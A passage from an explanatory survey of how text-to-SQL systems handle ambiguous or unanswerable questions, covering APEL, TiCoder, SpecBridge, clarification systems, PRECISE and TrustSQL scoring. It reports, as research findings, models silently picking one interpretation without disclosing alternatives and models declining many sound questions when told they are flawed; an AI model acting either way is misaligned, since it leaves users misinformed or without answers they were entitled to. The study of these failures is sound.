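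In a follow-up with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of nine readers noticed that the AI had tested a single price instead of a range, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. When the explanation also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. Clearer text can therefore help readers notice a simple flaw, but adding more text can make them miss it.

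Nobody has directly compared the two approaches by giving some people a paraphrase and others a tiny database for the same candidate queries. APEL's students still chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time. Some of the results were hard to work out, as when they had to add 170,115 and 50,456 or average eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measured simplicity only by the number of rows, which doesn't account for how hard the values are to work with.

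The work was also dull, and some students said they would not want to do it again. A batch of 30 questions took one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question. With an average of 2.5 students per question, each query took five to ten minutes in total. That may be acceptable for a test set that researchers will use for years, but few people would spend that long on an everyday question.

Vague questions caused a different problem. One was how many friends Kyle has, when the database contained two people called Kyle. Some students spent a long time guessing what the question meant, with nobody to ask. As with MISP's borrowed questions, people who had asked the questions themselves would probably have found them easier. But if a tiny database raises an issue the asker has never considered, the asker has no earlier intention to match and decides what the question means by choosing a result.

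### The link to scalable oversight

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of several outputs they prefer. This works poorly when people cannot tell which output is better. Zhong and colleagues present APEL as one way to address this problem. Annotators answer simple questions about what each program should do, and the system infers from their answers which program they would have preferred.

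APEL depends on the fact that a database query takes little compute to run on invented data and does nothing except return a result. Many programs also send messages or delete files, or run for weeks, and a person could not judge them from a result on eight rows. Zhong and colleagues point out that even for queries, APEL cannot distinguish a fast program from a slow one that returns the same results.

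Annotators also choose only among queries that the machine has proposed. For 12% of the questions in the study, none of Codex's candidates was right, so even perfect answers could not have led to the right query. An annotator could reject every result by choosing "none of the above", but this would not supply the missing query.

Stronger models often fail in the same way, because their samples agree with one another. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that coding models often repeat a single wrong interpretation of a task in every sample. This happened in 3% to 32% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and up to 5.5 times as often when they made the task descriptions vaguer. If a modern parser wrote the inner join every time, APEL would never show the manager a database with an empty department.

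### Invented tables before APEL

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), Pasupat and Liang had already used invented data to choose between queries. They started with questions that had known answers in Wikipedia tables, and searched for every query up to a certain size that returned the right answer. They found an average of about 25,000 queries per question, many of which were right only by accident.

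For example, a table of an athlete's races shows that the last first-place finish was in Thailand. A query for the first-place finish with the longest time also returns Thailand, because that race happened to be a relay. Pasupat and Liang shuffled the values within each column to create new tables. On one of them, the correct query returns China and the longest-time query returns Germany. For each question, they generated 30 such tables, selected the five with the highest expected information gain, and asked crowd workers for the answers.

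This removed 92.1% of the accidental queries in the cases where it worked. But Pasupat and Liang deleted any query that disagreed with the workers even once. They therefore lost the correct query in 9% of the examples and every query in 11.3%, partly because workers made mistakes or understood the question differently on the new table. When they tolerated one disagreement, they lost every query in only 3% of the examples, but they removed only 78% of the accidental queries. APEL's probabilities are a more flexible form of this tolerance, because a candidate's probability can rise again after one mistaken answer.

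### Tests for general code

The same method works for other kinds of program if a system can find short inputs that distinguish the candidates. At about the same time as APEL, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) applied it to Python in a tool called TiCoder, described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. One task was to write a function that checks whether a text contains lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder asks whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. If the user says no, TiCoder deletes every candidate that accepts that text. It prioritizes tests that split the remaining candidates in half.

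TiCoder's first evaluation used simulated users. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) later tested it with fifteen programmers, who looked for the correct function among five suggestions. They succeeded in 40% of the tasks without TiCoder and in 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded in 64%, which was not reliably better than working without TiCoder.

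In one test from that study, people's answers depended on how the question was asked. The function had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0, so the right answer was 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. APEL shows the competing results side by side, so people can at least compare the right answer with the tempting wrong one if both are among the candidates.

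Everyone in that study could program. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) warns that tests can suit non-technical users poorly and do not always save effort, since someone must check that the tests capture what the user wants. A layperson can judge a table with eight rows more easily than a line of Python, but APEL's evidence about laypeople comes from only eleven students.

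Other researchers have done more work on how to choose questions, usually assuming that people answer perfectly. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to select test cases for code, and explicitly ignores human error. In a guessing game, treating all candidates as equally likely worked better than using the language model's own probabilities, because the model was biased towards certain answers. APEL could have the same problem, because it relies on how often Codex wrote each query.

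Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, return to asking people about wording, such as whether "after 2020" means "> 2020" or "≥ 2020". APEL could instead show an employee who joined in June 2020 and ask whether she belongs in the result. In one of their examples, a question separates a candidate query that has a 20% probability from the rest, for an expected gain of 0.722 bits. The gain would be less than 0.08 bits if the person answered correctly only 70% of the time.

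In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a range of methods, from such tests, which take the least effort, to full mathematical specifications. He argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, whatever the method. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. The user can quickly choose between these results without knowing any code.

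To ask that question, a system must first produce both versions. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) has a model produce them deliberately instead of waiting for its samples to disagree. The model lists the points that a request leaves open, then writes two throwaway programs for each point that are meant to differ only on that point. The system runs both programs and keeps an input only if they return different results on it. The person then chooses between the results. On 40 programming tasks, each with one deliberately open point, two models found such an input for 92.5% of the points. The resulting record identified the intended decision in 85% of cases with one model and 90% with the other.

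For the manager's question, such a system would first have to identify "departments without employees" as an open point. It could then write one query that lists them and one that leaves them out, even if the parser would have chosen the inner join every time. The list of open points can get long, though. When Mitsui asked a model to look for ambiguities in requests, it always found the deliberate one, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all points concerned the deliberate ambiguity.

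## SpecBridge: language models that settle open choices without saying so

Mitsui instructs a model to search a request for points it leaves open. Xu and colleagues tested how often current language models report these open choices while answering ordinary questions about a database. A choice about how to compute the answer is open when the question's wording does not settle it.

SpecBridge's main example is a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose a shop rents two films for $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. Dividing the average price ($6) by the average rental period (four days) instead gives $1.50. The first calculation counts each film equally, while the second gives more weight to longer rentals. Both queries are short and correct, and a person who sees only "$2.00" cannot tell which one the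 parser ran.

The same choice once affected an economic debate. An influential study found that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year of data from New Zealand counted as much as decades from another country. When critics corrected the data and counted every year equally, they found growth of 2.2% a year.

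### One open request and two specific ones

Xu and colleagues built a program called SpecBridge that produces requests in sets of three. The three requests in the film set are identical except that one is for the average of each film's daily price, another is for the average price divided by the average duration, and the third is for the "average rental price per day", without specifying how to calculate it.

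This design separates three kinds of failure. A model that gets a specific request wrong has failed to compute the answer. A model that gets both specific requests right but returns only one interpretation of the open request has failed to report an answer it could compute. A model that raises a choice the wording has already settled has given a false alarm. Xu and colleagues scored the queries by running them, and used another language model to judge whether an explanation mentioned the choice.

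The researchers took the kinds of choice from real failures. If a model got a BIRD or Spider question wrong but succeeded when given an exact description of the reference query, the question's wording had caused the error, sometimes by leaving a choice open. SpecBridge then applied choices of these kinds to new queries on twelve databases. Two of the researchers reviewed the results and kept only sets where a reasonable analyst could intend either interpretation. After a further check against benchmark queries, 204 sets remained. Of these, 61 concern averages like the one for films, 47 whether to count rows or distinct things, 42 whether a cutoff includes the value itself, 29 missing values, and 24 ties, while one concerns a negation.

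This selection ruled out the manager's question about departments. Eight of the rejected sets concerned counts per group, with or without the empty groups. Xu and colleagues dropped them because benchmark queries almost never include unmatched rows. Among more than 12,000 questions that left the point open, only 5 had queries that did. This reflects what benchmark writers usually do, which may not be what users want. Zhong and colleagues, for example, corrected a Spider query because it dropped singers without concerts. Without the rejected sets, SpecBridge can't show how often a model would mention Archive.

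### Computed but not reported

The four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. The prompt included instructions to state any important assumption that the request did not settle, and to add SQL for any other interpretation the request supported.

Even with this invitation, the models usually returned only one answer to the open request. Among the sets where a model got both specific requests right, Sonnet returned both interpretations in 58%, Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and Luna in 15%. The models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of all sets. For the film request, where all four averaged the daily prices, Sonnet and Luna said there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave the other figure.

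Few of these omissions come from a lack of skill, because in 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out an interpretation, it wrote the missing query correctly when asked for it directly. The models also distinguished open requests from settled ones, since each raised the tested choice at most once in response to a specific request. When they stated their interpretation, it matched their SQL at least 99% of the time. A user could therefore read an accurate description of the query and still not learn that the question had another answer.

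Sampling several queries did not help much either. On 55 of the sets, no model produced both interpretations in more than 14 sets when sampled five times without explanations, whereas a single Sonnet response with an explanation contained both in 34.

Ties were the hardest case. Sonnet returned both interpretations for 68% of the sets about averages, 43% of those about counting and one of the 22 about ties. A request for the ten largest values contains no word that suggests a tie, and the choice of how to handle ties is hidden in the query's `LIMIT`.

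Not everyone would call that a failure. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the handling of ties as a convention that users could set once for all their questions, because otherwise nearly every question would count as ambiguous. Their rule is to return all tied items. A fixed convention avoids many pointless warnings, but people who don't know about the setting could still misread an answer.

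### What a single reference answer hides

If a benchmark's reference query averages the daily prices, a model that does the same without comment gets full marks, and so does a model that reports both interpretations. If the reference query divides the two averages instead, the benchmark records the first model's answer as an SQL error.

Xu and colleagues measured this on 79 BIRD questions that they had confirmed had a second valid interpretation with a different answer. The four models gave 316 answers, of which 80 matched BIRD's reference. Another 99 matched the other interpretation, so accepting both raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. BIRD's overall scores would rise much less, because the researchers picked these questions for having two answers. By their count, about one in ten of BIRD's development questions has a different answer under another interpretation.

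One of the 79 questions is "Who is the tallest superhero?" The reference returns one hero, although two are tied. Some other references look mistaken, like the one that counted rows instead of cities in Orange County. Another also counts rows, returning 2,260 for a question about bank accounts in North Bohemia when only 55 accounts fit the description. In either case, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference. Reference writers also disagree with one another. BIRD's references return a single row for more than 90% of open questions about a highest or lowest value, while those in two older datasets included in Spider do so for only 21 of 247.

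Some benchmarks accept more than one interpretation of a question. AmbiQT makes Spider questions ambiguous by changing the databases, for example by adding a second column whose name also fits a word in the question. It gives a reference query for each interpretation, but a question can have others that neither reference covers. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a model that counted friends for all 16 students in an AmbiQT database, including two who had none. Both references used an inner join and listed only the 14 students with friends, so neither matched the model's answer. The manager had the same problem, except that here the model kept the empty rows.

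### Giving both answers instead of asking

Since the models can usually compute the missing interpretation, Xu and colleagues propose a method they call Decide-Then-Answer:

1. One call to the model lists the possible interpretations and writes each one out as a complete request.
2. If there is only one, a second call answers it. If there are several, each gets its own call, up to a limit of four.
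3. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives, and can pick one of them.

With this method, Sonnet returned both interpretations for 78 of 111 open requests, and Sol did so for 62. With a single call using an existing prompt for ambiguous questions, they did so for 64 and 47. Xu and colleagues also report an average gain of 63 points over a system that gives one answer, but such a system cannot return both interpretations. The first step found no open choice in 86% to 90% of the specific requests, so the method usually added no extra interpretations to them.

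The method did less well on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to be ambiguous in their wording. In "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours", for example, the two-hour length could apply to both kinds of film or only to the comedies. Sonnet found every interpretation for 32 of 90 such questions and Sol for 37, so for most of them users would still have seen an incomplete list.

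If the user picks an alternative, the system adds that choice to the original request as an extra clause. Existing systems often have the model rewrite the whole request instead. Doing so lowered the share of correct queries by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.

Xu and colleagues then compared Decide-Then-Answer with asking a clarification question. A simulated user had one interpretation in mind and stated it in another turn if the first reply did not include an answer for it. On AMBROSIA, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests and ended with about nine more correct answers. On the request sets, it needed 41 fewer turns per 100 requests and ended with about three more correct answers. It produced more correct answers because the model needs no second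 attempt when its first reply already includes the correct one.

Many of the saved turns came from avoiding needless clarifying questions. In the AMBROSIA calculation, only 20 of every 100 user questions were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the 35 saved turns must have come from clear ones. A needless clarifying question takes up a turn, while a needless second answer only takes time to read, which the experiment did not count.

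The simulated user also always recognised the interpretation it had in mind. By the same measure, even a system that gave a single answer and stated its interpretation needed about 20 fewer turns per 100 requests than one that asked the user to clarify, because the guess was often right and the user always objected when it was wrong. Real people don't always object, and someone who meant $1.50 might accept $2.00 without noticing that the stated interpretation is not theirs. If both figures are on the screen, they can at least see that there is a choice, though they still have to understand the difference between an average of ratios and a ratio of averages. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested this with people.

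### Too many answers to show

Each SpecBridge request leaves one choice open, but real requests can leave several. One request in the ARCS benchmark is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue could be before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's. And 1995 could be the year of the order, the shipment, the promised delivery or the receipt. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 interpretations, more than a user would want to compare as finished tables.

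Hu and colleagues instead show four short multiple-choice questions in one panel. For vague words such as "high" in "high GPA", the panel has a slider for the threshold. Users can change any choice and immediately see a new result. They can also dismiss a question that doesn't apply.

With the model o4-mini and a simulated user, this approach produced the right result in 42.4% of tasks, compared with 43.7% for a free conversation. The user had about half as much to read and write as in the free conversation. When the model listed every interpretation as a full sentence, accuracy fell to 28.9%.

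The panel can include only the choices the model has found. GPT-6 Sol wrote a correct query for 75% of the tasks when it received the correct interpretation, but for only 52% when it had to find the open choices itself. It found every open choice and all the interpretations in 41% of tasks. The three models Hu and colleagues examined most closely were all poor at finding open choices about computation, the kind SpecBridge tests. People find this hard too. When the researchers rechecked their own annotations, more than 60% of the questions contained errors such as a missing ambiguity or interpretation, even though annotation took about two and a half hours per question.

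### When to ask and when to stop

*Sphinteract* (Zhao, Deep and colleagues, 2024) shows the user a query and its result first, and asks a question only if the user rejects them. One request in the paper's tests is "Where is the first 'BWR' type power plant built and located?" After the user rejects the first answer, Sphinteract asks what "located" means and offers the country, the latitude and longitude, the plant's name and country, or a reply in the user's own words. The user picks latitude and longitude but rejects the next query too. Sphinteract then asks whether "first" means the plant where construction started first or the one that began operating first.

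Zhao and colleagues allowed up to four questions and had GPT-4o play a user who could see the reference query. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 29% to 72% on KaggleDBQA, a benchmark covering eight databases, and from 32% to 59% on BIRD without the expert hints. A user who could only say "wrong" raised the scores to about 36%, so the multiple-choice questions accounted for most of the gain. When the model could stop asking once it detected no remaining ambiguity, it reached only 60% and 53%, because it often stopped too early.

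These gains assume a user who rejects every wrong query. Some of the gains also come from learning the benchmark's conventions. For example, when a question asks for the average weight for each position, the query the benchmark counts as correct returns the weights without the positions, but a real user would hardly complain about a query that returned both.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why models stop early. They used tasks from BIRD-INTERACT, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues in which requests leave out information that the system has to ask for. Its simulated user checks whether the task description contains the answer to a question before replying, so that it doesn't reveal other details. Li and colleagues selected 171 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve when given all the missing information.

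Without asking questions, the model got 23% of these right. When it could ask, it got 74% right. It asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 open points in an average task, so some of its correct queries rested on lucky assumptions. Li and colleagues then told it to list and rank its questions first. It planned 4.1 questions per task but asked only 3.3. It often became confident after a few answers and wrote the query without deciding that the remaining questions were irrelevant.

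Requiring ten questions per task instead of two raised accuracy from 65% to 89%, but about half of the questions then concerned minor points or things the simulated user couldn't answer. PlanPool, the researchers' method, keeps the list of questions outside the conversation. The model can ask a question, delete it or add another, but it cannot submit a query until the list is empty. Compared with planning by prompt alone, this raised the share of open points the model asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%. Wrong answers that left a point unresolved fell from 10.5% of tasks to 8.2%, or from about 18 tasks to 14. The improvement is small, perhaps because PlanPool cannot stop the model from deleting a question it should have asked, or add one the model never proposed.

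By contrast, AskWise is designed to avoid questions that cannot change the answer. Suppose a shop has three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL skips missing amounts when it adds, so total revenue is $100 with or without pending orders. Decide-Then-Answer would show this result once. But if someone later enters $50 for the pending order, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays at $100 without them.

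AskWise therefore runs each interpretation on several possible corrections of the data. It asks about a choice only after it finds two runs that differ only in that choice and return different answers, whereas MISP asks when a probability is low. AskWise stops asking when all the remaining combinations return the same answer. If the user says that only completed orders count, the missing amount no longer affects the answer, so AskWise doesn't ask about it.

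Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 sales tasks with four possible questions each. AskWise asked fewer than one question per task on average, and all its answers were right. When a system asked all four questions every time, 79% of them were irrelevant. However, the simulated user was always truthful, and the list of possibilities always contained the right one. When two language models had to propose the interpretations for 155 AmbiQT questions, they missed about three in ten of the correct interpretations.

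The researchers also swapped two values in one column of the AmbiQT databases. Before the swap, the two reference queries in all 1,206 pairs returned the same result. Afterwards, they returned different results in 424 pairs. The test doesn't show how often real corrections would expose such a difference. In the manager's firm, once Archive has hired a clerk, AskWise would ask about empty departments only if one of its possible corrections removed that clerk.

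| System | What it puts to the user | When it stops | Who answered in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide-Then-Answer | Answers to up to four interpretations | After the first reply, unless the user picks another interpretation | Simulated user |
| ARCS | All choices and sliders together | When the user has settled or dismissed each one | Simulated user, 8 people |
| Sphinteract | One multiple-choice question at a time | When the user accepts a query, or after four questions | Simulated user, 11 people |
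| PlanPool | Questions from a ranked list | When the list is empty | Simulated user |
| AskWise | Questions about meaning or data that can change the answer | When all remaining possibilities give the same answer | Simulated user |
| PleaSQLarify | Yes-or-no choices about parts of the SQL | When one query is left | Simulated choices, 12 people |

### What people did with the questions

Before building Sphinteract, Zhao and colleagues asked seven SQL experts to write queries for 64 KaggleDBQA questions, with at least three experts per question. The experts could write several queries for a question they found ambiguous. All the queries, including the benchmark's own, returned the same table for only five questions. For about half of the questions, most of the queries returned the same table. An extra column counted as a different answer, so these figures overstate how much the experts disagreed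 about meaning.

Eleven data scientists, engineers and graduate students, all of whom knew SQL, later used Sphinteract on ten difficult questions. They first worked until the query matched their own understanding of the question, so there was no reference query to score it against. They then received the benchmark's query and steered the system towards it, succeeding on about 90% of the questions, with minor variations allowed. They knew what the query should contain, as did participants in the MISP experiment that revealed the reference query.

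The participants used 2.18 interactions per question on average and typed their own reply about 45% of the time. Most felt successful and found the mental load low, but some complained that the system repeated itself. One said that a query had seemed decent until the system's questions led to a better one.

Hu and colleagues had eight people who regularly analyse tables try both a free conversation and the panel of choices and sliders. With each system, the participants worked on two questions from the benchmark and one of their own. They rated both systems from 1 to 7.

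| Average rating | Conversation | Choices and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Feeling rushed | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that the answer was correct | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| Clarity about how the system understood them | 5.13 | 5.75 |

The panel did better on every measure, but always by less than one point. Hu and colleagues did not report whether the participants' answers were right. Participants said that previews of the results helped them choose.

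*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) gives users the most to explore. It has GPT-4o write the query 50 times, groups the versions by similarity and shows them on a map. It then offers yes-or-no choices about parts of the SQL, such as whether to include a particular column, and ranks these choices by information gain, as APEL does. In tests with simulated choices, three to five turns were usually enough to leave only queries that return the same result.

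Twelve computer science students and professionals, all with some knowledge of SQL, used PleaSQLarify on five AMBROSIA questions. For each question, they described the groups of queries, explained how the groups differed and looked for the query that matched their interpretation. They completed 84.4% of these steps, counting partial solutions. Three people ran out of time after the fourth question.

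On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the system 5.92 for helping them recognise several interpretations, 5.75 for making decisions understandable, 5.67 for efficiency and 5.50 for control. They were comparing it with their experience of ordinary language models, which they did not use in the study. One participant felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

Four of the twelve participants said they had not noticed that a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of them realized that the question about films lasting two hours could mean exactly two hours or at least two. Five participants found a query they preferred to the one they had first intended.

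However, seven of the twelve participants failed to find their original interpretation for at least one question, and settled on another when the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives. They may have found a better question or just accepted what was available among the 50 samples. Participants who wanted to see every column, for example, rarely found a query that did this. The choices appear as pieces of SQL, which Chan and colleagues note mainly suits people who can read it. For everyone else, they suggest wording the choices as ordinary questions.

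## PRECISE and TrustSQL: declining to answer instead of guessing

Clarification questions and alternative answers help only if the database holds the answer and the system can find it. Otherwise the safest response is abstention, which means declining to answer rather than returning a query that may be wrong. PRECISE, a system from 2003, declined every question it could not match word by word to the database. Later systems estimate how likely a query is to be right and decline when the risk is too high.

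### A place for every word

In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (2003), Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz argued that people soon stop trusting an interface that misunderstands them. They compared such an interface to a mouse that usually responds to a click but occasionally takes the user to a random place. Their system, PRECISE, therefore answers only questions they call semantically tractable.

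To test a question, PRECISE ignores filler such as "the" and splits the rest into terms. The question is tractable if the terms meet these conditions:

- Every remaining word belongs to exactly one term, and at least one term is a question word such as "what".
- Each term matches a different item in the database, which can be a table, a column or a stored value.
- A term for a column pairs with a term for one of its values, and a term for a table pairs with a column or value in that table. The paired terms must also belong together grammatically.
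- No column is used twice.

A value can appear without its column. In "French restaurants", for example, nobody needs to say that "French" is a cuisine.

Popescu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The database has one table, Job, with the columns Description, Platform and Company. "HP" could be a company or a platform. "System" is a synonym for "platform", so it matches the column Platform, and "Unix" matches a value in that column. If "HP" were the platform, "Unix" would have no column left, so "HP" must be the company. The query returns the descriptions of jobs at HP that use Unix.

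PRECISE finds such assignments with a maximum-flow algorithm, which works out how much can pass through a network of pipes. Each term for a value sends one unit towards the exit, through a matching value and its column, and each column can carry only one unit. The word "what" counts as a value because it stands for the description the user wants. All three units get through if HP is the company, but only two do if HP is the platform, so PRECISE discards the platform assignment. It then checks the remaining assignments against the grammatical links that a separate parser found in the sentence.

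If several assignments remain and lead to different queries, PRECISE asks the user which one they meant. For example, "Systems analyst jobs in Austin" could mean jobs with the title "systems analyst" or analyst jobs in the area "systems". If no assignment remains, PRECISE asks the user to rephrase the question.

### No errors, and what that assumes

Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on several hundred questions that students had asked about three databases. It answered 97% of the restaurant questions, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the US geography questions. Every query it produced matched the one an expert had written. It also made no mistakes on 70 new questions for each database, while the precision of a rival system that learned from examples fell by an average of 5.6%.

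They counted a question as tractable if PRECISE answered it, so the percentages are the share of questions the program accepted. PRECISE rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because it did not know the word "neighborhood". It also rejected a question about the population density of major cities, because the database recorded density only for states. Replacing the unknown word with a synonym might have made the first question answerable, but no rewording would have helped with the second.

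Popescu and colleagues also proved that, for a tractable question, PRECISE finds every interpretation that meets the conditions, and no others. But the proof takes the lexicon and the grammatical links as given. PRECISE builds its lexicon from the names in the database and adds synonyms from WordNet. If a synonym is wrong for this database, or if the lexicon lacks the sense the user meant, PRECISE can return a wrong query without contradicting the theorem. With a larger lexicon, PRECISE would refuse fewer questions, but it could also misinterpret words in more ways.

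Parsers also make mistakes with grammatical links. In a follow-up, *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues combined PRECISE with a statistical parser and "light re-training". They reported in *PRECISE on ATIS* (2004) that PRECISE reached 93.8% accuracy on ATIS, a benchmark of questions about flights.

Even perfect matching would not prevent some of the silent errors described earlier. In the question about chemical sites, the state's name appears in the location column, so PRECISE could match it and return 2 instead of 213. If PRECISE accepted the manager's question about employees in each department, it would leave out Archive, because it joins tables by requiring equal values, as an inner join does. It would probably decline her question about headcounts in 2019, though, because nothing in the database matches "2019".

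### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Execution accuracy gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same score, zero, so a system that always guesses loses nothing. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, introduced a score that subtracts points for wrong answers:

| | Correct query | Wrong query | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database can answer the question | 1 | −*c* | 0 |
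| The database cannot answer the question | – | −*c* | 1 |

Here *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer, not the catch rate from the opening section. Suppose first that the database can answer the question, and that the query is right with probability *p*. Answering then earns an average of

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

and abstaining earns 0. The system should answer only if the first number is above 0, which means

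*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

When *c* is 1, a wrong answer cancels one right answer, so the system should answer if its query is more than 50% likely to be right. When *c* is 10, that probability must be above 10/11, or about 91%. On average, answering with a query that has an 85% chance of being right adds 0.70 points when *c* is 1 but subtracts 0.65 points when *c* is 10.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, trace this rule to work that C. K. Chow published in 1970. They also extend it to questions that the database may be unable to answer. If the chance of this is *ε*, abstaining earns *ε* on average instead of 0, so the threshold rises to

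(*c* + *ε*) / (1 + *c*).

When *ε* is 5%, the threshold is 52.5% for a *c* of 1 and 91.4% for a *c* of 10. In this version, *p* is the chance that the question is answerable and the query is right, so it cannot exceed 1 − *ε*. When *c* is 10, the system should therefore decline any question with more than a one-in-twelve chance of being unanswerable, even if the SQL looks correct.

### Systems that did worse than silence

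For TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues combined answerable questions from four datasets with an equal number of unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions need a column that does not exist. One asks for the average "attendance capacity" of shows, but the table records only attendance. A GPT-3.5 system averaged the attendance instead and returned 1326.4. Others ask for something SQL cannot do, such as finding the features that most influence attendance, or need outside knowledge, such as the advantages of diversity in an orchestra.

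Because half of the questions are unanswerable, a system that declines everything scores 50 out of 100 whatever the penalty. The table shows results for some systems on ATIS (questions about flights) and Spider.

| | Flights, *c* = 0 | Flights, *c* = 10 | Spider, *c* = 0 | Spider, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every question | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 with a filter for unanswerable questions | 88.9 | −2.5 | 67.1 | −126.5 |
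| The same, with an error detector as well | 54.5 | 51.4 | 67.6 | −41.5 |
| GPT-3.5, answering only if five samples agree | 66.2 | 41.0 | 50.7 | 29.8 |
| T5, declining questions unlike its training data | 67.5 | −9.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

Across all four datasets, only two scores, 51.4 and 50.1, beat declining every question when *c* was 10, and both came from systems that answered too few questions to be useful. The T5 system scored 50.1 on Spider by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. The GPT-3.5 system with both filters scored 51.4 on the flight questions but answered only 9% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 81.5% without the filters.

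These models are old, but Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026 with five models that could run several queries before answering. The questions concerned patients in intensive care, and only 3% were unanswerable. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those answers right. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.08 when *c* was 1 and −3.02 when *c* was 9, while declining every question scored 0.03. GPT-4o is also well behind the best current models, so its scores are weak evidence of how they would do.

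### Can recent models tell that a question is flawed?

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It pairs each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD with a flawed version, usually made by changing the question and sometimes by changing the database description. The flaws include ambiguity, contradictory conditions and missing data. Each model received both versions under three different instructions.

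| Instruction | Flaws detected | Original questions that got SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for the question | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors, so check it first | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

Under the plain instruction, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws. Newer models did not always detect more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 25%, compared with 42% for the older DeepSeek V3.2, although GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%, up from 26% for GPT-5.4.

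The last instruction is false for the original questions, but many models acted as if it were true. Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled much less often, writing SQL for 94% of them while detecting 92% of the flaws. A model can therefore detect flaws without declining most sound questions, but few of the models did both.

When warned that a question might contain errors, the models detected more than 90% of the contradictions but only 24% of the ambiguities. For an ambiguous question, answering several interpretations would often be more useful than declining. The flaws were artificial; a language model wrote most of them, and people checked the results.

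The share of refusals that are unnecessary also depends on how rare flawed questions are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed and that the system declines every question in which it detects a flaw. At the average rates for the middle instruction, it would decline 67 flawed questions and about 87 sound ones, so more than half of its refusals would be unnecessary. Some of those refusals might still be justified, because the original benchmark questions also contain errors and ambiguities.

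### Thresholds, votes and error detectors

The threshold formula requires an estimate of *p*. Lee and colleagues tried three ways to estimate it on TrustSQL: the probability of the parser's least certain token, agreement among five samples, and a separate model trained to recognise wrong queries. We can calculate from their scores how many wrong queries each method caught and how many right ones it withheld. The table covers answerable questions only.

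| | Hospital records: wrong caught | Hospital records: right withheld | Spider: wrong caught | Spider: right withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (T5) | 79% | 11% | 87% | 56% |
| Trained error detector (T5) | 23% | 9% | 68% | 19% |
| Five samples must agree (GPT-3.5) | 84% | 40% | 98% | 91% |

The confidence threshold worked well for hospital records, where T5 had trained on questions about the same database. On Spider, whose test databases were new to T5, the threshold withheld more than half of the correct queries. *Calibrated Interpretation* found that how well confidence matches accuracy varies across models and datasets, so a threshold that suits one database may not suit another. Requiring five samples to agree removed nearly all the wrong answers on Spider, but it left fewer than 5% of the questions with a correct answer.

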